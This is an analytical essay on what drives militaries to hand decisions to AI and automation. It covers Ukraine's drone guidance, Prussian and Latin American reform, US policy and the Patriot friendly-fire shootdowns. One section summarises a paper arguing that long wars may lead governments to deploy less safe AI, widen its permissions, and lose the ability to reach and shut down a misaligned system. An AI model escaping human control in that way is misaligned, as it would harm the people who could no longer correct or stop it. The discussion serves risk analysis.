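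Ukraine's manpower shortage is also not fully separate from wartime learning, since it comes partly from the war's many dead and wounded, and heavy losses are one of the results armies respond to. But if shortage alone were driving delegation to AI, Russia would have much less reason to pursue it, yet the experts UNN interviewed saw no fundamental difference between the two countries' military AI.

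AI would have become better and cheaper in these years even without the war, but the war gave both armies a reason to delegate to it. Ukrainian developers rely on open-source software and commercial chips, and Russia's drones contain many American chips. The ability to follow a moving object also predates the invasion. Skydio developed it for consumer drones in 2014 and used it to film athletes. Ukraine started to buy drones with such functions in quantity only after jamming had made manual control unreliable.

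Ukrainian defence technology companies raised about $129 million in 2025, with the largest investments in AI and software, according to KSE Institute. Investors considered software less risky than making weapons and less subject to export restrictions. They would therefore have favoured AI guidance over fibre-optic cable to some extent even if the two had worked equally well at the front.

Wartime learning best explains why drones took over steering from their pilots in the last few hundred metres. Jamming interfered with pilots' control, automated guidance solved that problem cheaply, and purchases grew after crews had tried it. Saving labour better explains the use of automatic search for video and intercepted speech.

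### What one war can test

The war shows that learning can spread at least one kind of delegation without any elimination, but it does not show how often this happens. The two armies are not even independent cases, since they buy from the same cable suppliers, copy each other's hardware and react to each other's jamming. An army that faced an enemy with few jammers might never have had to give up manual control.

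The war provides little evidence about whether elimination would push states to delegate to AI. Ukraine was in the greatest danger in February and March 2022, when Russian columns threatened Kyiv and Ukraine did not yet have a significant number of drones with terminal guidance. If Kyiv had fallen, a historian might later have counted Ukraine as a state eliminated because it lagged in military AI, although AI would have had almost nothing to do with it. Ukraine's survival since then has also depended heavily on foreign money and weapons, so it doesn't prove that delegation saves states.

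Success with autonomy in a single drone also does not show that software can command an army. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, it was the first fully unmanned operation of the war, but people still steered the machines remotely and made the decisions. An army also learns little from thousands of small strikes a day about whether software should choose where to attack next.

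Ukraine may already have the data for a better comparison of cable-controlled and AI-guided drones. Mission Control logged more than 3 million reports of strike missions between March and the end of September 2026. Analysts could use such records to compare AI-guided, cable-controlled and hand-flown drones sent against the same kind of target on the same stretch of front. If cable-controlled drones hit about as often as AI-guided ones, then at short range price and supply would be the main reasons for pilots to hand over the last seconds of control to AI.

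## Fear, imitation and reform outside wartime

The armies in Ukraine can see every day which of their methods fail. Most armed forces are at peace, so they have no combat results of their own to guide how much they delegate to machines. Rivalry can still influence them, because they may fear a future war, have lost a past one, or copy another army that looks successful.

### When extinction stops being a threat

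Anticipation means changing in peacetime because of an expected war. The historian Bret Devereaux argues that states used to do this because they had to. In *Fireside Friday* (2023), a post on his blog ACOUP, he asks whether the Russian army's dismal performance in Ukraine might be normal. A good army is expensive even when it never fights, and to maintain one, a government must tax or conscript voters and promote capable officers over well-connected ones. Devereaux thinks states accepted this because they knew that weak states were conquered.

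That threat has faded, in his view, because industry made factories a better investment than conquest and nuclear weapons made total war ruinous. His example is Venezuela, which is rich in oil and badly governed. In an earlier century a neighbour would have annexed it, but today holding the country would cost more than the oil is worth. In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Venezuela's army was too weak to stop the raid, but the United States did not annex the country, and the state survived.

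If 1% of states are conquered each year, a ruler who expects to govern for 20 years faces about an 18% chance of conquest and has good reason to worry. At 0.1% a year the chance is about 2%, and a coup is probably the greater danger. Devereaux argues that when conquest is this unlikely, governments build whichever army carries the least political risk for them. Secure democracies prepare for policing and humanitarian missions. Autocrats divide their forces so that no general can overthrow them, as Russia did by keeping its national guard and the Wagner mercenary group outside the defence ministry.

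If he is right, states that still face conquest should have better armies. He names Israel, Taiwan, Poland, Finland and Ukraine as likely exceptions to the decline, along with the United States, which keeps a strong army to uphold the international order. He leaves open whether China and India are also exceptions.

Finland fits best. It kept conscription and a large reserve after the Cold War, when most of Europe gave them up. In *Hypotheses on the implications of the Ukraine-Russia war* (2022), the political scientist Barry Posen writes that he thinks Finland may also be the only developed country in Europe that more or less kept its plans for civil defence, evacuation and a war economy. Poland now spends more than 4% of its national income on defence. But neither country has fought a major war recently, so their record is evidence of effort but not yet of competence.

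The other cases fit the theory less well. Taiwan cut compulsory service to four months in the 2010s, while China was rapidly building up the forces that might invade it, and returned to a full year only in 2024. Russia seized Ukrainian land in 2014, yet Posen notes that before 2022 Ukraine conscripted few people and did not train them for combat. He thinks Ukraine would have done much better if it had taken the threat more seriously.

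Israel's failure in October 2023 is the case most relevant to AI. Its army had lined the Gaza border with sensors and remotely operated machine guns, which let it guard the fence with fewer soldiers. People still fired the guns, so Israel had automated surveillance more than firing. Hamas disabled many of the sensors and guns with small drones and broke through the fence in dozens of places. Israel had good reason to fear its enemies, yet it had relied on technology that a cheap attack could defeat.

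Fear of extinction seems to make armies try harder, but it does not guarantee that they prepare for the right war. Governments can misjudge the threat or rely on an ally to counter it.

States without such fears may still put machines in charge. Machines let a democracy avoid unpopular conscription, and let an autocrat do without the talented young officers that a good army needs. Such governments might delegate a great deal without making their forces any better at fighting.

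### Prussia after 1806

Defeat could lead a complacent state to reform when fear had not. The usual example is Prussia, whose army Napoleon's forces destroyed at Jena and Auerstedt on 14 October 1806. Prussia lost about half its territory in the peace, and a later treaty limited its army to 42,000 men. Within seven years of the defeat, it had introduced universal military service and was helping to drive the French out of Germany.

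Prussia could not tell from the battles alone what it needed to change. Avant's *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* (2000) studies why European states replaced hired foreign soldiers with their own citizens. Many Prussians blamed the defeat on the old army's lack of committed citizens, but Avant finds many other causes. The commander, the Duke of Brunswick, wasted time defending a cautious plan. Princes insisted on separate commands, and the king refused to use spies. At Auerstedt the Prussians outnumbered the French by almost two to one, so French numbers cannot explain that defeat.

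Conservative officers sensibly proposed punishing the incompetent, improving training and keeping a professional army. Reformers, who had worked out their ideas before the war, wanted to tie military service to citizenship. They won largely because the defeat discredited the king's conservative advisers, and he appointed reformers, including Gerhard von Scharnhorst, to the commission investigating the defeat. The commission proposed letting commoners become officers by examination, ending the harshest corporal punishment, and creating an army of Prussian citizens. Its allies in government wanted to abolish serfdom and eventually create a national parliament.

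Avant doubts that victory in 1813 proved the reformers right, because the new militia was poorly trained and the king had adopted some conservative proposals too. Napoleon had also just lost most of an army in Russia, and Prussia had powerful allies. But other countries saw that a citizen army had won, and Prussia's later victories made it a model for much of the world.

The king's support for reform lasted only as long as the crisis. He did not create the promised parliament, and in 1819 the war minister, Hermann von Boyen, resigned when the king gave the regular army closer control of the militia. The new military schools and the war ministry survived, partly because the officers who worked in them now had an interest in keeping them.

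Avant compares Prussia with France and Britain and concludes that reform is most likely when a shock discredits the old methods and the ruling group is divided about them.

| Case | Shock | Ruling group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France after the Seven Years War | Defeat | Divided | Reform |
| Prussia before 1806 | None | Divided | Plans, no reform |
| Prussia after 1806 | Defeat | Divided | Reform |
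| Britain after losing its American colonies | Defeat | United | Little reform |
| Britain after 1815 | None | United | No reform |
| Britain around 1870 | Embarrassments in the Crimea and India | Divided | Reform |

Britain's response to losing America shows why defeat is not enough to bring reform. Rich men bought officers' commissions, and both they and Parliament liked the system. Parliament thought men with property would not help a king seize power. So Britain kept the practice for almost another century, until reformers could point to Prussia's success.

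All six cases fit the theory, but a historian who already knows that a country reformed will find it easier to see divisions among its rulers. The last case also requires a loose definition of a shock, since Britain was on the winning side in the Crimean War.

A state that lost a war to an enemy with more autonomous weapons would face the same argument Prussia did. Some officers would blame the generals, and others would say the army had kept too many decisions in human hands. If the second group had a plan ready, the state might delegate even if bad leadership had caused the defeat. Armenia shows that a defeated state need not respond this way. After Azerbaijan's drones helped to defeat it in 2020, Armenia bought drones, but also a lot of artillery, radars and air defences, mainly from India and France.

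### Losers in Latin America

Prussia's recovery is famous partly because it was unusual. In *Bringing War Back in* (2021), Schenoni argues that victory tends to strengthen states and defeat to weaken them, sometimes for generations. He studies Latin America between 1865 and 1913, where losing states survived, so historians can trace what happened to them. Many losing states in Europe disappeared, which makes the long-term effects of defeat harder to see there.

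Latin America's wars were serious enough to have such effects. By Schenoni's count, Latin American states fought eight international wars from 1820 to 1914, and European states fought eleven. The Latin American wars lasted 25 months on average, compared with six in Europe, and killed 1.23% of the population, compared with 0.29%.

War requires soldiers and taxes, so at first it strengthens the central government, and people in the capital who favour a strong state gain power over landowners and local strongmen. Whether they keep that power depends on the war's outcome. After a victory, their opponents look like traitors, so even rival parties come to accept the stronger state. After a defeat, the public blames the people who built up the state and led it into war. Their opponents take office, cut the army and bureaucracy, and try to stop anyone from rebuilding them.

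Schenoni measures the strength of the state partly by its revenue and its miles of railway, since a government needs some control over a region before anyone can build a line there. He compares losers with winners using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of defeat = (loser after − loser before) − (winner after − winner before)

Suppose two countries each have 500 miles of track before a war. Years later the loser has 700 and the winner 1,500. The estimated effect is 200 − 1,000, or −800 miles, although the loser's network grew. The method therefore measures how far losers fell behind winners, and that gap may be mostly because the winners did well. It also assumes that without the war both would have grown by the same amount.

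Paraguay is the starkest case. It had one of the strongest armies in the region when it went to war with Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay in the 1860s, with at least 30,000 soldiers. It lost the war and much of its population. From 1870 to 1899 its army averaged about 1,400 soldiers, and revolts, which had been rare, became common. To check whether Paraguay and Peru would have declined anyway, Schenoni also compares each with a weighted mix of other countries that resembled it before its defeat. He uses the mix to estimate what would have happened if the country had not lost.

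The War of the Pacific, which Chile won against Peru and Bolivia in 1883, is harder to interpret. Chile took nitrate-rich deserts, and taxes on nitrate exports later provided about half of its government revenue. Peru lost land it had been taxing. Schenoni accepts that the spoils helped winners in the short run and attributes the lasting difference to institutions. But Chile kept the nitrate fields for decades, so its railways and revenue could have outgrown Peru's for a long time even if defeat had left Peru's politics unchanged.

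Schenoni's later book of the same name, *Bringing War Back In* (2024), treats Prussia after 1806 and Germany and Japan after 1945 as apparent exceptions. He argues that they recovered because new conflicts soon forced them to mobilise again. That fits West Germany and Japan, which were on the front line of the Cold War. It fits Prussia less well, because the reform commission began work in 1807, about six years before Prussia went back to war with France.

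A weaker state can still improve its army. Peru hired French officers in the 1890s to teach in its military schools. But Schenoni's evidence is a serious problem for the view that losers learn reliably. Chile, which had defeated Peru, brought in German instructors in 1885, about a decade before Peru hired the French.

Large-scale delegation to AI would require money, engineers and a working defence ministry, and a defeated state may have lost all of these. Politics could matter as much as money. If a government relied on autonomous weapons and lost a war, voters might turn against its whole programme even if the weapons had worked well. After a victory, the programme's supporters would run the army for years, whether or not the software had helped win the war.

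### Prussian training and Prussian helmets

Chile copied Prussia after winning a war, so defeat does not explain its choice. The first explanation for such copying is threat. Posen belongs to the realist school of international relations, which expects states in an anarchic system to look after their own security. Inventing a new way of fighting is difficult and risky, so the easiest and safest way to keep up is to copy what has already worked. States therefore closely watch wars they are not fighting in, though Posen adds that they sometimes misread them.

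The lessons countries draw from a war depend heavily on when they look. In June 2022 he expected the war in Ukraine to make other countries reconsider conscription, civil defence, nationalism and their dependence on foreign suppliers, but his list did not include small attack drones. A country that had copied Ukraine's army that summer would have missed how much it changed by 2025.

Resende-Santos (2007), in *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914*, applies a similar theory to South America. Chile copied the Prussian system wholesale, including its weapons, conscription, officer training and general staff, and its neighbours then had to compare their own armies with Chile's. The timing of the region's reforms supports his theory. Chile had taken land from Peru and Bolivia and was close to war with Argentina several times around 1900. It introduced conscription in 1900, and Argentina followed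 in 1901. Countries farther from this rivalry, such as Colombia, reformed later, some of them with Chilean instructors.

J. C. Sharman, who showed how rarely states die, offers a second explanation in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). He argues that rulers often copied Western armies because they looked modern and legitimate, whether or not such armies suited local wars. Rulers can use an army in the approved style to show foreign governments and their own people that their country is a proper state. Avant notes that sociologists often describe copying in this way, and that such copying can seriously damage a state's security.

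Both sides can cite the Chilean army as evidence. Its soldiers adopted the goose-step and the spiked helmet, which cadets still wear on parade. *The Grand Illusion* (Sater and Herwig, 1999) argues that Chile adopted only the most superficial parts of the German model. A review of the book in the Handbook of Latin American Studies sums up the army as badly fed, poorly equipped and corrupt, and adds that many of the German trainers sought profits from arms sales and land deals.

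Both explanations can be right. Threat explains well when South American states began to copy and which went first. It also explains why Chile, which had earlier trained officers in France, turned to Germany after Prussia beat France in 1871. Legitimacy better explains what the copying produced, because a government that cared only about the next battle would have spent money on food for its soldiers before helmets. Chile has not fought a major foreign war since 1883, so there is no wartime evidence of how well its Prussian-style army would have performed.

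Appearances can also have a military purpose. Argentina's generals could count Chilean rifles and watch Chilean parades, but could not easily tell how well the troops were fed. If the display made them more cautious, it gave Chile some security. The new armies were useful at home too. In South America, major revolts by groups outside the government fell from about 22 a decade between 1830 and 1899 to about nine a decade between 1900 and 1929. Coups did not fall in the same way, since the stronger armies could still carry them out.

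### Military AI bought for show

If states copy because they feel threatened, those that buy military AI should also do the expensive and invisible work of collecting data, retraining officers, testing the software against jamming and changing the rules on who may fire. The most threatened states should start first. If states copy for legitimacy, they should buy what looks good at an exhibition and publish an AI strategy but leave the chain of command alone, adopting AI while delegating almost nothing to it.

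Buying drones for show can still be dangerous, because rivals have to guess whether the buyer has really handed decisions to software. Argentina could count its rival's rifles, but a drone on a parade ground looks the same whether a pilot flies it or software picks its targets. A general staff that sees a rival's new drones may assume they are automated and automate its own defences in response, so one country's display could lead another to actually delegate.

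AI that is useless against a foreign army could still work well against the government's own citizens, as the South American record suggests. For example, software that recognises faces in a quiet city doesn't have to withstand jamming. A government that bought AI mainly to impress could therefore still end up relying less on its soldiers and police.

### Plans, purchases and weapons in use

States do not use everything they display, so it is important to separate what states outside the Ukraine war have announced from what they have bought and fielded.

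American plans have been the most explicit. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. It had reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems for the 2026 fiscal year. Another programme, Drone Dominance, aims to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones by the end of 2027, mainly remotely piloted ones.

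China's military doctrine has called for "intelligentised" warfare, built around AI, since at least 2019. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed large underwater drones, four-legged robots and uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside fighters. Outsiders can't tell from the parade how many of these are in service or which decisions their software makes. Chinese diplomats have supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but they define these so narrowly that the ban would cover very little.

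More recently, European governments have moved from plans to orders. The European Union wants a network of drone defences fully working by the end of 2027, and Britain plans to connect its sensors and weapons through a "digital targeting web" by the same year. In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved initial orders worth about €540 million for attack drones from two young companies, Helsing and Stark. Some of the drones are for the brigade that Germany is stationing in Lithuania, close to Russia, which fits the view that threats drive governments to buy weapons.

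The most widely used military AI gives advice. The American Maven system searches images and other data for possible targets and presents them to officers, and NATO bought a version in 2025. People may check such advice only briefly. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had often spent about 20 seconds checking each person a system called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts cross-checked. Israel used Lavender during a war, so this case is poor evidence of what armies do in peacetime.

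### The argument over human judgement

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts several types from this review, including human-supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden attacks. Because the directive is the department's own policy, the department can change it without a new law.

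In an AI strategy memo of January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. His judgement rested on anticipation, since no American defeat had shown that slow adoption was dangerous. Many governments are also reluctant to make commitments about the responsible use of military AI. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration on the subject, and neither the United States nor China signed.

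The same memo called for contracts that would let the military use AI models for any lawful purpose, which led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic already worked with the Pentagon but refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. Pentagon officials said they did not intend to use the models for either, but that a supplier could not dictate terms to the military. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said current models were not reliable enough for them.

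On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

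Posen expected states to become warier of depending on foreign suppliers. In this case the US government was just as wary of depending on a domestic company, and it had alternatives. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for classified work. According to OpenAI, the contract barred the military from using them to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. That limit is only as strict as the policy, and Directive 3000.09 lets some weapons fire without a person's approval.

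A developer's refusal also matters more when few other companies can do the same work. Many small companies can write terminal guidance software for drones, but far fewer can build a model that reads intelligence reports and drafts a plan of attack. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have little influence over how drones steer, but they could have considerable influence over how much headquarters delegates to AI.

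## When each mechanism predicts delegation, and whether it is reversed

Armies are delegating decisions to machines in both war and peace, so an increase in delegation does not by itself show what caused it. But elimination, within-war learning and the peacetime channels would increase delegation at different times, in different states and for different tasks.

| | Elimination | Within-war learning | Fear, imitation and reform |
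|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers delegation | A state that delegates little dies | Poor results in battle that a machine could improve | A new threat, a rival's apparent success or a past defeat |
| When it rises | Slowly, with jumps after conquests | In bursts, months into a war | In peacetime, after leaders come to feel threatened |
| Which states lead | Those that already delegated before the war | Those doing the fighting | Threatened states with money, then their imitators |
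| Which tasks go first | Whatever the winners had already automated | Frequent tasks with quick, clear results | Tasks that planners expect to matter, or that impress |
| What happens after the war | It stays, unless conquered states return | It stops rising, and bad results may already have reversed it | It follows the threat up or down |
| What would count against it | Delegation rises while no state dies or loses ground | States at peace delegate as early and as far as those at war | Delegation rises just as fast in states with nothing to fear |

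Under elimination no government changes its methods, so average delegation can rise only when a state dies or loses ground to another. At the rate states have permanently died since 1816, this would take centuries to have much effect. The average would stay almost flat, with a jump after each large conquest. The states in the lead would have begun to delegate before the war, for their own reasons.

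A conqueror also spreads all its practices at once. If it had automated both its artillery and its payroll, both practices would spread as it took territory, even if only the artillery had helped it win. An army that learned from the same war would copy only the automated artillery. So if useless kinds of delegation spread along with useful ones, that is some evidence for elimination, though wholesale imitation, like Chile's of Prussia, would produce much the same pattern.

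Delegation that spreads through elimination is hard to reverse because the states that kept people in charge no longer exist. Their methods could return only if an occupied state were restored or a new one formed. Elimination cannot explain a rise in delegation during which no state disappears or loses territory, and it explains little of the growth of military AI since 2022. No member of the United Nations has disappeared since then, and although Russia has seized part of Ukraine, many states that neither gained nor lost territory have also adopted more military AI.

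Learning leads to delegation later, because an army first has to see a method fail and then complete a learning cycle. In Ukraine, this took a few weeks for some software updates and about three years for terminal guidance. Each task should have its own burst of delegation, which begins when the enemy finds a way to disrupt the manual method. Armies should delegate drone steering early, but they may never delegate the decision to open a new front. In a war shorter than one learning cycle, the only delegation is what armies prepared beforehand.

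In peacetime, leaders have to guess which tasks will matter. Delegation should rise after a change in perceived threat, with a delay for budgets and contracts. It can also rise in countries that have never used AI in war and could not build it themselves. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* points out that smaller states can now license general-purpose models from large companies, which spares them most of the cost of developing their own.

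The same report estimates that military spending on AI worldwide doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. Most countries were at peace, so fear and imitation could explain much of the increase, but so could AI's rapid improvement in those two years and companies' eagerness to sell it. Spending also measures how much militaries adopt AI rather than how much they delegate to it.

### Separating war from threat

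Ukraine is both fighting and threatened, so its drones alone cannot separate the effects of learning and fear. A comparison with two other kinds of country would help. Suppose that over three years the share of firing decisions that machines make rises from 10% to 50% in a country at war, from 10% to 25% in a threatened neighbour at peace, and from 10% to 15% in a distant country with no enemies. The distant country's five points reflect cheaper technology. The other effects are then:

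fear and imitation = (25 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 10 points

fighting = (50 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 25 points

These figures are invented. With real ones, the second result would probably understate learning, because the neighbour would have copied some of what the country at war had learned. If the neighbour adopted each method a few months after the country at war, it was probably copying. If it reached 50% at the same time, the fighting had added nothing. Nobody can yet do this calculation properly, because governments do not publish the share of decisions that their machines make.

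Air defence is one case that wartime learning does not easily explain. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists systems with autonomous functions that the United States and other countries have had for decades, including the Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system on ships, the Patriot air-defence system, and Harpy-type loitering munitions. Many of the countries that bought such weapons were at peace. Western navies were alarmed in 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles, and during the Cold War they expected to face many such missiles at once.

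So states at peace acquired the ability to delegate this task before they had any combat results of their own, as fear and imitation predict. But as Scharre said, crews have rarely used the automatic modes in combat. States may buy these modes in peacetime, but war determines whether crews use them.

### Wars outside the great powers

Most wars are not between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) asks whether these other wars could make people more likely to lose control of advanced AI. These wars include civil wars, proxy wars, and wars between a great power and a smaller state, such as the war in Ukraine.

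They argue that a long war makes delay dangerous. If making an AI system safer also makes it slower, less capable or less autonomous, a government that fears defeat may use a less safe version in command, logistics or intelligence. The same fear may persuade the government to widen the system's permissions by giving it access to secret data, letting it issue orders, or letting it act without anyone's approval. If the system were misaligned, meaning that its objectives did not reflect the limits people intended, each of these permissions would make it more dangerous.

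Kempkey and colleagues think the case for wider permissions is strongest in fragile states, where a long war draws money and staff away from government offices. AI might then replace the officials who would otherwise have supervised it. This route to delegation would differ from the learning in the table, because a ministry could hand its work to AI for lack of staff, without any result in battle prompting it.

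They call this part of their argument "the most speculative of the three". The other two are that such wars make great-power war more likely and terrorism more harmful. They do not estimate how large the effect would be. It also depends on the warring parties obtaining AI systems capable enough to pose a serious risk of escaping control.

They raise good objections to their own argument. War could make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, since a failure might be disastrous. Safer systems might perform almost as well. AI could strengthen a weak government by improving its records and reducing corruption. They are also unsure whether these wars would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition in AI already creates.

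The evidence from Ukraine supports both their worry and the objection about caution. The army bought large numbers of terminal guidance systems, but DevDroid left automatic firing out of its machine guns for fear of hitting Ukrainian soldiers. But Ukraine has a functioning government and a large technology industry, so its experience is weak evidence about fragile states. A government that cannot staff its offices may also lack the electricity and records that an AI replacement would need.

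Kempkey and colleagues' most tentative claim is that mistakes made in such wars would be hard to correct. Leaders who expected an early lead to be decisive might build AI deep into their infrastructure, where it would be hard to remove, and its failures might appear only many years later. Outsiders might not learn of a failure in a war zone or be able to tell that AI had caused it, and they might have no safe way to reach the system and shut it down. Satellite images would help outsiders learn of a failure but would do little to help them reach the system safely.

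### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Learning should be able to reverse delegation as well as spread it. If a machine performs badly in battle, an army has a reason to give its decisions back to people. The US Army had such a reason in 2003, when its Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires at a target only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) is an insider's account of how the army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and warned against the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He therefore has some interest in showing that he was right, but official inquiries support much of his account.

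Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier US system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much easier to make. The army first fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

They used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each engagement. The war lasted about six weeks, so crews had to rely on what engineers had already prepared. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* mentions a flurry of false Patriot targets early in the war, and Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. But no Patriot hit a friendly aircraft, and the army came home with great faith in the automatic mode. That faith may have rested on poor evidence, because analysts later disputed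 how many Scuds the Patriots had stopped.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. Its software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, concludes that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited.

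The inquiry found many contributing causes. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although the threat from Iraq was much narrower. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery's crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

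US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a story from DVIDS, the US military's media service. If so, another crew following the same rules could have made the same mistake.

Within days, commanders put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look, but they left the automatic mode on. On 2 April, Hawley writes, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, searching for a missile that did not exist, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

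The AI Incident Database includes a press account of Central Command's report that describes the start of the error differently. In that version, the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and headquarters accepted the misidentification. In both versions, people at headquarters could have caught the error but did not. The standby order had added a human decision, but the person who made it did not realise they were deciding to fire.

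The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The army was lucky that no more Iraqi missiles came. If Iraq had kept firing, commanders might have had to choose between letting missiles through and trusting the software again.

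The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in 2003 there were only those nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also found that the encrypted friend-or-foe signal had worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

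According to Hawley, the army accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks before firing, and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Similar errors recurred in later tests of upgraded software, especially when events did not follow the script. The British recommended checking each aircraft's transponder after take-off and warning its crew of any failure. They could improve their own aircraft but had to rely on liaison officers to follow up on the American system.

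Learning can therefore reverse delegation, and can do so quickly when an order is enough. Restoring the skill people need to exercise control well takes much longer, and in 2017 Hawley thought the army was still a long way from doing so. He wants expert crews who know when to trust the machine, but he doesn't want them to approve every shot, because a large missile attack could overwhelm them.

Returning the decision to people would not have ended such accidents. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the Patriot shootdowns alongside those of three airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. People decided to fire in all three cases. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that navy investigators blamed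 a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*.

To decide whether reversing delegation is wise, an army would need to know how often people and machines make such errors under similar conditions. The published summaries of the 2003 inquiries do not compare these error rates.

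### What battle results miss

Battle results are a good guide for tasks that an army repeats often and can score immediately. Suppose guidance raises a drone's hit rate from 15% to 75%, roughly the improvement reported in Ukraine. An officer could fire ten guided drones and buy the guidance if at least five hit. With this rule, the officer would reject guidance that worked that well only about 2% of the time, and would buy guidance that did nothing only about 1% of the time.

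Rare failures take far more trials to find. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500. If every flight carries the same risk p, the chance of at least one shootdown in n flights is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At that rate, an exercise with 1,000 friendly flights would have only about a 5% chance of producing a shootdown, and an even chance would require about 14,000 flights. The actual risk varied greatly, and a jet with a broken transponder near an isolated battery faced a much higher risk than most. Testers can therefore find rare failures sooner by deliberately combining faults, if they think of the right combination.

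Wider use also makes rare failures happen regularly. An error that happens once in 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of 100 drones. An army that then used a million of them should expect about 100 such errors. If the errors were strikes on its own troops, the army might stop using the drones, but only after many soldiers had died.

Some failures depend on how long a system has been running. In 1991 the Patriot missile system had a timing fault that grew until the crew restarted it. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours when it failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Israeli users had noticed the fault two weeks earlier and their feedback led to a fix, but the corrected software didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

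Other harm comes so late that few people connect it with its cause. After the 1991 war, Hawley writes, the army gave Patriot less experienced crews and trained them less. This contributed to Patriots shooting down friendly aircraft twelve years later. Operators who mostly watch a machine also lose practice, so they are slower to notice problems and take over, but this doesn't show in the results as long as the machine works well.

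Even a failure that everyone notices may not lead to better software. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, argues that armed forces often leave software development to contractors and give the soldiers who will use it little say. A Patriot crew could start to doubt a missile track the day after an accident but had no way to rewrite the criteria that had produced it. Small drone companies with engineers close to the front can respond much faster, though mainly to the faults that crews report most often.

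Hit rates do not measure political control. An army could win every engagement while ministers gradually stopped understanding the plans that software drafted for them, or lost the practical ability to halt an operation. Kulveit and colleagues feared that rulers would no longer depend on soldiers who could refuse orders. Such refusals matter most when a ruler turns the army on the population, and fighting a foreign enemy does not test whether they would still happen. Elections, court cases and mutinies give some evidence of who is in control, but they happen far less often than drone strikes.

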